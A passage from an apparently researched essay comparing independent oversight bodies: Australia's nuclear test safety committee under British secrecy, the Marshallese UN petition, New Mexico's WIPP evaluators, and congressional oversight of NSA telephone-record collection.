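Australian officials sent the candidates' names to London for comment before approaching any of them. Britain raised no objection but insisted on security vetting, and the committee could bring in other experts only with British consent. Mark Oliphant, Australia's best-known nuclear physicist and Titterton's superior at the university, was left off the committee. According to a file note from March 1955, Titterton said that William Penney, who led Britain's weapons research, wouldn't accept Oliphant. Penney told the inquiry that he had been informed Oliphant was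 a security risk and had worried about relations with Washington. He later came to admire Oliphant and rejected the idea that he had been a security risk.

### What Britain showed the committee

To predict fallout, a scientist needs to know the rough power of the explosion, its height above the ground, and the winds at every height the cloud will reach. The committee could check the winds because Australia had its own meteorologists, but it had to get information about the weapon from Britain.

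Britain gave the committee the least information about the two Mosaic explosions at Monte Bello in 1956, which used light elements to boost the yield. The committee never saw an assembled weapon or learned how the explosives were arranged or how much fissile material each device contained, so it couldn't check the British estimates of yield. Penney expected Australia to ask for filters that had sampled the radioactive clouds, and he recommended handing them over only after some of the short-lived isotopes had decayed. The delay would have made it harder for Australian scientists to work out what the bombs contained. Days before the first explosion, he advised Charles Adams, the scientific director, not to show the committee any significant details of the weapon, but added that "you must make minor concessions".

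The Royal Commission also identified a problem that more goodwill might not have solved. The Australians had to ask the right questions to get the answers they needed, and knowing what to ask required a good deal of background information.

### The decision to fire the second Mosaic bomb

In May 1955 Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, asked Menzies for permission to hold the two Mosaic tests the following April. Eden promised that neither would be more than two and a half times as powerful as the 1952 bomb, and that fallout would be less than a fifth of that bomb's. Menzies's government agreed in principle. It doesn't seem to have asked why Britain now proposed April, when earlier advice had been that only October had suitable weather. The committee first met in July and resolved that the tests should wait until it had ruled on the hazards.

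The committee's members joined the British team on HMS *Narvik* in May 1956. On the day they arrived, the operational commander, Commodore Martell, put the first test on standby. The members told him they didn't know enough about the devices to do their job. Martell was surprised to learn that they could veto a firing, because his orders gave him the final decision. The test still went ahead in mid-May, and the committee assured ministers that there had been no hazard whatsoever to life on the mainland, without mentioning its difficulties in getting information.

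The members pressed harder over the second test. A letter from the British defence ministry said Adams was "in considerable difficulty" with them and had been forced to be very restrictive about the weather. On 30 May Martin asked for quarters on another ship until the weather improved, and for a private room on *Narvik*, because the committee feared its interests might clash with the British team's on the day before firing. The British agreed to release more information as long as only the members saw it. At this point the committee was behaving much as Menzies had intended.

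The public learned much less. Beale had said the second device would be smaller than the first. British officials knew it would be larger, but they did not correct the statement after their representative in Australia explained that it was meant to play down the test.

Britain fired the second bomb, the most powerful weapon ever exploded in Australia, on 19 June. The committee later said its decision had been unanimous, but no record survives of any meeting it held on the ship, so nobody can reconstruct how the members weighed the forecast. The chairman told Beale conditions had been ideal for the mainland's safety. McClelland and colleagues called that statement "grossly misleading and irresponsible", and found that both Mosaic tests had gone ahead in a hurry and in marginal weather.

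Newspapers soon reported that the cloud had drifted inland. Beale conceded that some of it had, while the committee's chairman cabled that it was safely over the sea, 100 miles from land. Arthur Fadden, the acting prime minister, reassured the public by pointing to the committee's members, "the only persons in a position to judge the matter". The committee's report to Menzies contained a map, drawn before all the data had arrived, that wrongly suggested the cloud had missed the mainland. Parts of both Mosaic clouds crossed the coast and dropped fallout. The amounts were within the limits used at the time, although at Port Hedland they exceeded the dose levels later adopted for the public.

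The committee had a reason to sound more certain than it was. The government had said that no weapon should be fired unless conditions were right, so admitting any risk would have meant admitting that the committee had failed. The government seems to have been content with assurances it couldn't question because the evidence for them was secret.

### Better information, and firings that broke the rules

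The committee received more information for the next series, the four Buffalo explosions at Maralinga later in 1956. Penney told it the expected yields and the height of each burst, and the British showed it more of the weapons. If a lack of information had been the only problem at Mosaic, the problem should have ended with Buffalo. McClelland and colleagues judged that the committee had enough information to advise the government properly on both Buffalo and the three Antler explosions of 1957.

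The committee began well. In August 1956 it told the cabinet that Aboriginal people just outside the prohibited zone, who wore little and slept on the ground, would receive more radiation from the same fallout than people with houses and heavier clothing. It therefore set a lower limit on fallout than it would have accepted for the white population, and said that no area more than 100 miles away should receive that much twice. The cabinet adopted the lower limit for everyone.

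The committee's veto also had some effect without being used. Penney had flown members of parliament to Maralinga to watch the first explosion on 21 September, but he called it off. He cabled London that he had cancelled without a last-minute fight "undoubtedly ending with their veto". The firing went ahead six days later, although the fallout was forecast to exceed the agreed limit. The inquiry found fault with all four firings.

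| Buffalo explosion | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| One Tree | Predicted fallout broke the agreed conditions, and measurements beyond the town of Coober Pedy confirmed that it exceeded the limit |
| Marcoo | The rule allowed no forecast of rain within 500 miles; forecasters expected rain within 250 miles, and some fell within 100 |
| Kite | Fallout lightly contaminated Maralinga village, where the test staff lived |
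| Breakaway | Predicted fallout exceeded the limit in inhabited country, and heavy fallout overlapped with that of an earlier test |

In three of the four cases, the forecast showed the problem before anyone fired the weapon. The committee had the information, had written most of the conditions and could have stopped the tests. It left no minutes of its deliberations at any of the major tests, so its reasons for not stopping them are unclear. The members may have trusted their own safety margins or grown reluctant to delay a large British operation. For the Antler series the next year, they accepted about double the contamination that the government had approved for Buffalo, and the fallout from the last explosion still exceeded the limit at the edge of the inhabited zone.

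### Aboriginal people in the fallout area

The committee's calculations about Aboriginal people were useful only if someone knew where those people were, which Britain had never kept secret. Walter MacDougall, the native patrol officer, spent years travelling the region and knew many of the people there, but the area was too large for him to cover, and during Operation Buffalo he also had two inexperienced colleagues to look after. Officials had chosen Maralinga on the false assumption that its traditional owners no longer used the land. They discouraged reports that people were still there and ignored those they received.

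McClelland and colleagues found "ignorance, incompetence and cynicism" in the arrangements for Aboriginal safety at Buffalo. They wrote that if the explosions injured or killed nobody, that was a matter of luck. The Milpuddie family entered a contaminated area, and the inquiry couldn't rule out that this had harmed them. Security officials seemed at least as worried about having their own failures revealed as about the family. During Antler, people were living as close as 130 kilometres to the test sites. Some remained in the prohibited zone for another six years, and some of those told to leave died.

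At Monte Bello the committee hadn't considered the special exposure of Aboriginal people, although some communities lived on the nearby mainland. A member with ties to the people downwind would have been little help in checking a bomb's yield, but might well have asked where people camped and who would warn them. The exposed people had knowledge that the experts lacked, but they had no way to contribute it.

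The amount of illness the tests caused is uncertain. The inquiry thought fallout had probably caused some cancers in the Australian population, but could not estimate how many.

### Titterton and the minor trials

Between 1953 and 1963 Britain also carried out about 600 "minor trials", most of them at Maralinga. These used conventional explosives to test parts of nuclear weapons, or to find out what a fire or crash would do to a weapon. Their explosions were small, but one series, Vixen B, used about 22 kilograms of plutonium and left the worst contamination on the range. The committee reviewed the plans for these trials but had no power to veto them, and no Australian was ever present at a firing site.

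After Titterton became chairman in 1957, information from Britain increasingly went through him. In February 1959 he recommended that year's trials to the government before he had seen the details, and the committee ratified his decision afterwards. That June Penney wrote to ask him how best to get approval for burning plutonium at Maralinga. Titterton foresaw no serious difficulty, and asked for Penney's agreement before putting the proposal to the committee. He then told ministers that the trials would involve plutonium. The defence minister, Athol Townley, replied that he had complete confidence in Titterton and was "not troubled very much by the trials in themselves".

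Britain planned to add the Vixen B trials in 1960 and again consulted Titterton first. He thought the existing approval covered them and advised against a new formal request because it would lead to detailed questions. A senior British official agreed that they should "proceed without going through the normal channels". In April the committee told the government that it accepted the safety arrangements, partly because of a recent British briefing that only Titterton had attended. Nobody wrote up the minutes of the committee's six meetings around this time, so what he told the other members is unknown.

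The board that managed the range complained in May that it had been told too little to make a recommendation. Martin, who was no longer on the committee, insisted on written evidence. Titterton then suggested that the British say the trials would have no fission yield at all, which he knew was untrue. A British scientist later accepted at the inquiry that a Vixen B trial was a "very small atomic explosion". The defence department set up its own channel to the British, and Titterton's influence declined.

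The British had put cobalt-60, a strongly radioactive tracer, into one of the Antler weapons. The inquiry believed that Titterton was the only committee member who knew, and neither he nor the British told the Australian responsible for radiation safety at the range. Staff found cobalt-60 pellets by accident months later and were exposed to radiation while collecting them.

McClelland and colleagues concluded that Titterton was "from first to last, 'their man'", and would hide information from his own government and committee when he thought it suited Britain. They also said the committee as a whole was at times deceitful and had allowed unsafe firings. The misleading assurances about Mosaic came while Martin was chairman, so removing Titterton would not have solved every problem.

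### Titterton's defence and later assessments

Titterton defended himself in a letter that the committee endorsed in August 1960. He called the charge that the committee had approved trials without knowing whether they were safe "completely without foundation". He wrote that Britain had always kept to the letter of its agreement on written information, had answered every question, even marginal ones, and had gone well beyond the agreement's requirements in conversation. He warned that loose accusations might destroy the mutual trust on which the committee depended.

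Some of this is probably true. The agreement entitled Australia to little information about the minor trials, and the British may have told a scientist they trusted things they wouldn't have put in writing for a stranger. But the other members and the government couldn't check what Titterton had heard, and he had advised the British on how to avoid questions. The inquiry regarded the mutual trust as the problem. Titterton could lean towards the British without being bribed because he shared their outlook and depended on them for information, which are two of the routes to capture.

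In 1983, a government advisory body on radiation had reported that every test met the criteria for safe firing and that it had found no evidence of injury to any Aboriginal person. McClelland and colleagues dismissed the report as neither objective nor impartial, because all but one of the people the body had spoken to had an interest in showing that the precautions had worked.

The inquiry's findings were less one-sided than its language about Titterton. *Britain has left Australia with a million-year nuclear legacy*, a newspaper article from December 1985, noted that the inquiry found radiation protection for the test staff to have been good, and that French tests in the Pacific had dropped more fallout on Australia than all twelve British ones. The article also said that Britain had offered in the 1960s to clean the range well enough for people to live there permanently, and that the safety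 committee had declined. The committee was wrong to assume that nobody was likely to live on the contaminated land even in the distant future, because the traditional owners wanted to return.

Later writers still disagree about how Titterton got his position. Oliphant's exclusion surprised Britain's official historian of the tests, according to Pearls and Irritations. Roff (2023) lists as unanswered whether the inquiry was fair to say that Titterton had been planted on Menzies, and whether Australia gave sufficient "informed consent" to the development of the British hydrogen bomb on its territory. The evidence that Titterton was planted is weaker than the evidence of how he behaved once appointed, most of which is in his own letters. On consent, Eden had told Menzies that the Mosaic devices would be atomic and not thermonuclear. That was accurate about the explosions, but Penney later testified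 that thermonuclear weapons were the top priority and the reason for the tests.

By 1956 the committee understood the weather and the likely fallout fairly well, but the weapons less well. It was in a position to represent the government, which had already decided to host the tests and wanted them to go smoothly. The people downwind had not chosen the committee and could not hold it to account. The Aboriginal people around Maralinga had no evaluators of their own like those New Mexico later had for a nuclear waste repository.

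### The Marshall Islanders' petition

People in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific, did have an official representative. The United States administered the islands as a United Nations trust territory and was supposed to govern them in the inhabitants' interest. It also tested nuclear weapons there. On 1 March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over inhabited islands.

The Marshall Islanders complained to the UN seven weeks later. *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954) opened by saying that it should not be taken as a rejection of American administration. According to a U.S. State Department summary, the islanders asked for the tests to stop or, if that was impossible, for extraordinary precautions. The people at risk had therefore stated what they wanted and what they might accept instead, which nobody had asked Aboriginal people to do.

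The petition went to the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised such territories. Its petitions committee considered draft resolutions from the Soviet Union, from India, and jointly from Belgium, France and Britain, but adopted none, according to the U.S. State Department's *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*. Britain had exploded two weapons of its own in Australia the previous October. On 15 July the full Council voted nine to three for a three-power resolution that left the decision to the United States. The resolution recommended that the Americans continue testing if they considered it necessary "in the interests of world peace and security", the New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported in *U.N. Approves U.S. Tests* (1954).

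The islanders got assurances in return. A British minister told Parliament, in an answer recorded in Hansard, that the United States had accepted a recommendation to take all possible precautions. American officials promised that islanders moved because of the tests would suffer no financial loss. Much of the expertise available to the United Nations Trusteeship Council also came from the United States, which ran the tests. In the memo *Consideration by the United Nations Trusteeship Council*, Bugher (1954), the director of biology and medicine at the US Atomic Energy Commission, described joining the American delegation for the hearing.

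The Australian committee could stop a test but had no tie to the people at risk. The Marshallese could speak for themselves before the UN Trusteeship Council, but their legal trustee, the United States, was running the tests, and the Council let it decide whether to test. In March 1956, just after officials had told the islanders to expect more tests, Marshallese representatives met a UN Visiting Mission and repeated their 1954 requests.

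## New Mexico's own evaluators of a nuclear waste repository

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a repository 655 metres underground, in a bed of salt in southeastern New Mexico. The US Department of Energy buries waste from nuclear weapons production there, mostly rubbish and sludge contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. Most of the waste sits in ordinary steel drums that will be crushed and corroded within a few years. The department relies instead on the salt, which slowly creeps inwards and closes around the waste. Federal standards require an assessment of how well the site will hold the waste for 10,000 years, so most of the people at risk haven't been born.

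In 1978, when the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) was still a plan, New Mexico set up the Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG), a team of scientists and engineers, to check the US Department of Energy's work. The department paid for the group. Much of the evidence was geology and engineering that the EEG could publish, unlike the bomb designs that Britain had kept from the Australian committee. Few residents could have judged that evidence for themselves, though.

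### How New Mexico set up the group

The state already had a committee of ten scientists and academics advising the governor on WIPP. *Independent Oversight of Radioactive Waste Management* (Timm and Fox, 2010) traces that committee partly to the federal government's lack of openness with New Mexico about radioactive waste. The EEG, which gave the state full-time experts, began as part of the state's health and environment department, with money from a Department of Energy contract. According to the Southwest Research and Information Center, an Albuquerque campaign group that opposes WIPP's expansion, the department did not choose the EEG's staff, control which issues it studied or approve its reports before publication.

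New Mexico strengthened its position by suing. Congress had told the department to sign an agreement with the state on consultation and cooperation, but the state's attorney general, Jeff Bingaman, thought the draft gave New Mexico too little protection. When the department decided to start building anyway, Bingaman took it to court. According to *An Analysis of WIPP after Five Years of Independent Oversight* (Fox and Timm, 2011), the July 1981 settlement provided for more geological studies, timely exchange of information and a way to resolve disputes. The department also promised to help the state obtain the resources for a "meaningful independent review".

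A 1988 federal law moved the EEG to the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology, a state university, and Congress renewed its authorization twice. The department still paid for the EEG by contract. *A Rationale for Maintaining the Double Containment Requirement for Plutonium Shipments* (Channell and Anastas, 2003) lists a staff of 17, including health physicists, a geological engineer and a radiochemical analyst.

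The EEG could check some of the department's measurements itself. It began monitoring radiation around the site in 1985, fourteen years before any waste arrived, so that it could later distinguish a leak from existing radiation. It also ran its own radiochemistry laboratory in nearby Carlsbad.

### Pressurized brine near the repository

In 1975, before the EEG existed, a borehole struck pressurised brine in the rock beneath the salt, and geologists moved the site about 11 kilometres southwest. The area contains oil, gas and potash, so people who have forgotten about the repository might one day drill through it into a brine pocket, and the pressure could carry radioactive material to the surface. In 1982 the EEG published estimates of the radiation doses from such an accident.

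In 1980 the EEG brought geoscientists together to identify the unanswered questions about the new site. The next year the department declared that it had studied the site adequately. The EEG disagreed, and as a result of the state's lawsuit, the department committed to the eleven reports and six further investigations that the EEG had recommended.

One of these was to deepen WIPP-12, a borehole 1.6 kilometres north of the centre of the site. The department had stopped drilling it in 1978 at 834.5 metres, at the top of the formation that can hold brine. Late in 1981 the drillers went deeper and hit pressurized brine at 919.5 metres. Chaturvedi and Neill (2000), in *Resolution of Site Characterization Issues at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, write that the planned repository would have come within 170 metres horizontally of the borehole. The EEG, where both men worked, recommended reversing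 the layout to put the waste south of the centre. The department agreed, and the repository is now about two kilometres from WIPP-12.

Fox and Timm, who are much more critical of outsiders' demands on WIPP, also credit the EEG with this change. But its benefit was limited, because the brine appears to extend under the new location too. Neill and Chaturvedi acknowledge this in *Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP*, although they consider the rock there less disturbed. In 1983 the EEG expressed confidence in the site but asked for more work.

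The EEG could establish more than an ordinary reviewer because the state had secured a way for it to get new evidence. An auditor with every document in the department's files would not have found the brine in WIPP-12, because nobody had yet drilled deep enough to reach it.

### The first transport container

The department expected to need about 24,000 shipments to bring the waste to New Mexico from weapons sites across the country. The container it designed, TRUPACT-I, broke two rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that certifies such containers for commercial companies. The container had no separate inner vessel, which the commission required for most shipments containing more than 20 curies of plutonium, and it had vents that continuously released gas through filters. The department could certify its own containers if its standards were as safe as the commission's.

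The vents limited the strain from changes in air pressure. They were also a way to control hydrogen, which can burn or explode and which forms inside the drums when radiation breaks down plastic and other organic material. The EEG answered that a filter could fail, that the vented area might be weak in a crash, and that there were other ways to control hydrogen.

The EEG pointed out the lack of double containment in 1983 and called the design unacceptable for use in New Mexico in 1985. Its full analysis followed in June 1986, and its later director sent a copy to the commission with Silva (2000). The EEG estimated that accidents would release radioactive material about 12 times over the life of the project with the existing design, and 0.02 times with double containment. A very severe accident could eventually cause 10 to 30 cancer deaths, and a second containment vessel would cut that number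 by at least 60 to 80 percent. These figures depended on assumptions about rare crashes, and the EEG later conceded that the expected benefits were "largely subjective".

The department raised the serious objection that a heavier container would carry less waste, so trucks would have to make more trips and more people would die in ordinary road accidents. It predicted 30 percent more shipments, while the EEG predicted 5 to 10 percent more.

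In May 1986 the Department of Energy announced that it would try to redesign the container, but it then paid for a panel to consider whether double containment was necessary. When it became clear that the commission would not certify TRUPACT-I, the Department of Energy asked the Department of Transportation to approve the container instead. New Mexico's governor and four of its members of Congress objected. The Department of Transportation replied with questions and pointed out that the commission had the authority to approve such containers. In 1987 the Department of Energy agreed with the state to use only containers the commission had certified, and Congress later made this a legal requirement.

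The replacement, TRUPACT-II, had two sealed vessels and no continuous venting. Silva compared what one trailer could carry under each design:

| | TRUPACT-I | TRUPACT-II |
|---|---|---|
| Containers per trailer | 1 | 3 |
| Drums per trailer | 36 | 42 |
| Cost of containers and trailer | $760,000 | $675,000 |
| Empty weight of containers | 34,600 lb | 35,955 lb |

Both sides had been too pessimistic about double containment. The old design would have carried more than the new one only when the drums were especially heavy, as they were in about a fifth of the first 89 shipments.

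The argument resumed in 2002, when the commission proposed dropping the double-containment rule. Consultants to the department had projected that handling the inner vessel would expose workers to an extra 19 to 28 person-millirem per container (the sum of all the workers' doses). Channell and Anastas checked the records at WIPP and found that workers there had received only 0.70 person-millirem per container from all their waste handling. They also calculated that the inner vessel would reduce total exposure, because its steel shields drivers and people along the road.

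### Influence without a veto

The EEG had no power to stop the project. In both disputes its analysis changed the project because people with legal power used it: the attorney general in the first, and the governor, members of Congress and federal regulators in the second. The same was true when the department wanted to put waste underground for experiments, at one point 200,000 drums of it, before showing that WIPP met the disposal standards. A 1992 law required the department to show that the experiments would be relevant to meeting the standards, and in 1993 it dropped the plan after the EEG and other reviewers urged it to do so.

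The EEG had less success in delaying the opening. *The WIPP Journey to Waste Receipt* (1997) stated that the department had addressed all relevant safety issues. The EEG still wanted a list of issues resolved as the department prepared to begin disposal, but the first waste arrived in March 1999.

The EEG's standing with residents probably came from its openness as much as its expertise. It distributed its 90 technical reports for free and reported publicly to legislative committees. Timm and Fox write that before WIPP opened, people saw the EEG as more willing than the department or the regulators to listen to the public's concerns. Their company later took over the EEG's oversight role, so they had little reason to flatter it. Campaigners against the department's plans also defended the EEG in 2004, although it had endorsed the site two decades earlier. This is good evidence that people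 who disagreed about WIPP could rely on the same evaluators, though it doesn't measure what ordinary residents thought.

Someone who wanted no repository could still object that the EEG was too close to the project. The EEG described itself as neither a proponent nor an opponent, but its recommendations made WIPP easier to defend. Neill and Chaturvedi count it as an achievement that the EEG kept the department's safety assessment going after a court struck down the disposal standards, which saved time when new ones arrived. The EEG opposed the department repeatedly and in public, so this isn't evidence of capture. But its task was to evaluate the repository's safety, and people who objected to having one at all needed a different representative. Timm and Fox thought citizens' groups had more leverage than the independent reviewers because the groups could go to court.

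Fox and Timm argue that lawsuits, protests and requirements that lacked a sound scientific basis caused long delays, and that some precautions may have been more dangerous than the problems they addressed. For example, their company judged that workers building massive concrete barriers underground would face more risk than the barriers would prevent. They mainly criticize opponents and regulators, and did not object to the EEG's advice on the brine. Even at $2 million a year for all 26 years, the EEG would have cost about $52 million, compared with an expected $19 billion for the whole project.

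### The end of the funding in 2004

The EEG closed because the Department of Energy stopped paying for it. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Officials point to cuts in New Mexico's funding* (2004), a contract that began in fiscal 2000 set the budget at slightly more than $1.5 million, and the department raised it to $2 million in 2002 after the EEG complained that it couldn't do its job. In April 2003 the department announced a cut to $918,000. After some argument it paid $1.6 million and let the EEG keep its staff by borrowing from the next year's money. It then set the next year's budget at $1.5 million, which left enough to operate only through April 2004. Congress had authorized the EEG but had not given it its own line in the federal budget, so the department could decide how much funding to provide.

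The department blamed financial mismanagement by the EEG. Timm and Fox repeat the charge of "inadequate fiscal management and control" but give no details. Critics suspected retaliation. Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group* says that the department wanted to send highly radioactive sludge to WIPP, which New Mexico opposed, and that Senator Pete Domenici had proposed ending the state's power to inspect waste containers before disposal. Activists speculated that the EEG had lost its money for criticizing Domenici's proposal. Representative Tom Udall said the department had "never really liked the EEG or its independence".

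The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove retaliation. The EEG was spending faster than its final budget could support, although the department had permitted the borrowing that made the shortage worse. Whatever its motive, the department was able to close the group that reviewed its work while the state's governor, Bill Richardson, a former energy secretary, was publicly defending the group.

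The state's environment department took over the radiation monitoring. In 2005 the Department of Energy, which had been instructed to restore independent oversight, hired Timm and Fox's company, PECOS Management Services. New Mexicans again had an evaluator, but this time the agency imposing the risk had selected it. PECOS chose its own tasks and said it worked independently, but it needed the Department of Energy's authorization to get information from other contractors, and it gave the department its results before they went online.

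Later reviews were less frequent. After a waste drum breached in February 2014, New Mexico Tech, the university that had housed the EEG, assembled an eight-person team to review the incident. In a 2016 settlement, the Department of Energy agreed to fund outside reviews every three years, which led to its *Third Triennial Review Final Report* (2025). Even so, the Center on Global Energy Policy (2025) found that data on WIPP were limited and not very accessible to state and local officials considering their own repository.

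### Whether New Mexicans consented

The EEG's mandate was technical evaluation, and nobody had authorized it to consent to the repository for anyone else. New Mexico's elected government had a better claim to speak for residents. It negotiated important safeguards by suing, but the federal government had already decided to build the repository, and the state was not free to refuse it.

New Mexicans came closer to consenting to have the EEG judge the risk for them. Their own government had created it, and they could read its reports and press their representatives to act on them. But the department could end the arrangement without the state's agreement, and the state could not then withdraw its acceptance of the waste already underground. The arrangement also left out people in other states along the truck routes, so six western governors had to write to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission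 in 2002 to object to its plan to drop double containment.

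## Congress and the secret collection of telephone records

New Mexico's evaluators could publish their findings, but they needed officials with legal power to act on them. By contrast, the members of Congress who knew that the government was collecting Americans' telephone records could vote to end the programme, but they weren't allowed to tell the voters who had elected them that it existed.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting the records soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. In 2006 the government brought the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law that Congress had passed after the attacks. The public found out on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* reported it, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

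### The secret reading of Section 215

The records listed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. They could still reveal a lot. In the Congressional Record's *Ending Bulk Collection of Phone Records* (2013), Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee, gives the example of someone who calls a psychiatrist three times in a week, twice after midnight.

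Phone companies supplied new records every day, and the NSA kept them for five years. Before searching them, its staff needed a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a number was linked to terrorism. A search could show that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and their contacts in turn. If every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would cover about a million phones.

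Section 215 allowed the FBI to obtain records "relevant to an authorized investigation". Most readers would probably have taken this to mean records such as a suspect's bank statements or hotel bills. The government argued that nearly everyone's call records were relevant, because analysts could find unknown terrorists' calls only by searching the whole collection. In May 2006 a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the programme without writing an opinion, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The court considers surveillance requests in secret and normally hears only from government lawyers. Its judges renewed the order about every 90 days, but none explained in writing how Section 215 allowed the programme until August 2013.

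The judges could end the programme, but they depended on the government to tell them how it worked. In January 2009 the Justice Department learned that an automated system had been checking incoming records against an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers. Fewer than 2,000 of those numbers met the court's standard, though officials had sworn to the court that the NSA was following the rules. The agency said it had thought the rules covered only "archived" data. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The NSA's director admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

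Walton said he no longer trusted the government to make sure its staff obeyed the court. He let the collection continue because officials had repeatedly called it vital to national security, but he made the NSA get the court's permission for each number it wanted to search. Six months later he lifted that requirement and imposed more detailed rules. Defenders of the system point out that the government reported these violations itself, but the alert list had broken the rules every day for more than two years, and the court had no way of knowing until the government reported it.

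### Who in Congress was briefed

Section 215 was due to expire, and Congress extended it in 2010 and again in 2011. Members' access to information before each vote depended on their chamber and committees.

| Who | Before the 2010 vote | Before the 2011 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and judiciary committees | Briefings, the first court order and the government's application | The same |
| Other senators | A five-page briefing paper | A similar paper |
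| Other House members | The five-page paper | No paper |
| Members' personal staff | Nothing | Nothing |
| The public | Nothing | Nothing |

Members had to read the paper in a secure room, within a limited time. They couldn't make copies or take their notes with them. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee didn't pass the paper on to other members, so most of the House voted without having had access to it.

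A few leadership and committee staff had security clearance for the material, but members' personal staff could not get it. This was a serious handicap, because legislators normally rely on staff, law professors, journalists and campaigners to work out what a law means. In this case, members could question only the officials who ran or defended the programme. Wyden adds in the Congressional Record's *PATRIOT Sunsets Extension Act of 2011* (2011) that Senate rules prevented anyone from discussing a classified briefing on the floor.

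The paper disclosed the most important fact, that the court's orders covered "substantially all" the calls handled by certain companies, including calls within the United States. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the paper contained no legal analysis and left out that a single search could open the records of thousands of numbers. It mentioned technical problems and human error, but not Walton's conclusion that the NSA's systems "were never adequately designed to comply" with the rules. A member who read the paper carefully would have known roughly what the NSA was doing but had little basis for judging whether it was legal or well run.

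### Warnings from Wyden and Udall

Wyden and another senator, Russ Feingold, realised in 2007 that the government was using the Patriot Act to collect records in bulk. They wrote classified letters asking officials to publish the government's interpretation of the law, but the officials refused. From 2009 they also warned the public, in letters and articles, that it didn't have all the facts. Mark Udall of Colorado took Feingold's place on the committee in 2011 and joined the effort.

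On 26 May 2011, as the Senate prepared to extend the Patriot Act for four more years, Senator Ron Wyden gave his best-known warning. When Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the act, he predicted, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He said it was almost as if there were two Patriot Acts, and many members of Congress hadn't read the one that mattered (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public*, 2011).

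A voter who heard this speech would have known that something was wrong, but not that it involved telephone records or affected her. She could have asked her senator to vote against the extension, but she couldn't have explained what she objected to. If a senator who supported the programme had replied that Wyden was exaggerating, the voter couldn't have told who was right. Wyden later said that the rules didn't let committee members "tap the truth out in Morse Code". If he had broken the rules, he would have lost his seat on the committee and could no longer have monitored the programme.

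Wyden and Udall proposed an amendment to get round this problem by making the attorney general publish the government's legal interpretation without describing any particular programme. They withdrew it after the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, promised hearings, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011). The Senate majority leader also agreed to work towards a later vote if the hearings didn't satisfy them. The extension passed that week.

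The two senators had more success in private. They invited colleagues to secure rooms to explain what the NSA was doing, and many of them then opposed the extension. They also spent much of 2011 asking the agencies for evidence that a separate programme, which collected email records in bulk, was useful. The agencies couldn't provide any, and the government closed the programme that year. In March 2012 the senators told the attorney general that they had similar doubts about the telephone programme, but received no reply.

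### Clapper's answer

At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden tried to get James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, to acknowledge the programme. He asked whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir." Wyden asked, "It does not?" and Clapper replied, "Not wittingly," according to a transcript from PolitiFact.

Clapper's answer was false. After the Snowden leak, he apologised to Feinstein and called the answer "clearly erroneous", as Vermont Public's *Clapper Apologizes For Answer On NSA's Data Collection* (2013) reported. He said he had misunderstood the question.

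The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argues that the committee shared the blame. Its members already knew the true answer, so Clapper can't have deceived them. But they let the public believe the false one for twelve weeks, until the leak. The committee could have announced that the hearing record contained errors, without revealing any secrets.

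That would have been a small step, and failing to take it did more harm than ordinary silence. People who can't see the evidence might reasonably assume their representatives would object if an official told them something false, so the committee's presence at the hearing made Clapper's answer more believable.

### The oversight board's findings

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Congress gave it its current form in 2007, but it had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office only days before the Snowden leak. After the leak, senators from both parties asked the board to investigate. Its five members saw classified court opinions and internal reports, and the NSA showed them how the programme worked. Officials reviewed the board's report for secrets before publication, but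 the board said the resulting changes did not affect its analysis or recommendations.

Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the programme, for four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the government collected them.
- If everyone's calls were "relevant", the word would no longer limit anything.
- The law covered records that a company already had, but the court had ordered companies to hand over new ones every day.
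- The law allowed the FBI to obtain records, but the NSA was receiving them.

They also found that the programme violated a separate law restricting when phone companies may give customers' records to the government.

To measure the programme's usefulness, the board examined the government's examples. Officials had listed 54 successes against terrorism from the telephone programme and another programme that targeted foreigners' communications. Only twelve involved the telephone records. The board found no case among the twelve in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group, but the FBI might have found him without them. In most of the other cases, the records had confirmed what the FBI already knew or shown that a foreign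 plot had no American connection.

Two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. Both considered the government's reading of the law reasonable and noted that more than a dozen judges had accepted it. Brand thought the database's main benefit was being available immediately if someone planned another large attack. She thought the intrusion was small, because the records had no names attached and people looked at very few of them. Cook said the majority put too much weight on whether the programme had stopped an attack. She thought that helping investigators decide which leads to follow was also valuable.

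The programme's seven years without a major success don't disprove Brand's argument, but the same argument could justify collecting almost any kind of record. The majority's findings are better evidence of what the programme had achieved. Even the dissenters agreed that the NSA should keep records for less time and follow contacts for two steps instead of three.

The board explained and criticized a secret programme in public, which the congressional committees had not done. However, it did so after the leak, when the government had already declassified much of the information. The board noted in its report that nearly all the government's recent disclosures concerned programmes that had already leaked. It's therefore unclear how much the board could have published without Snowden's leak.

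### Did reauthorization amount to approval?

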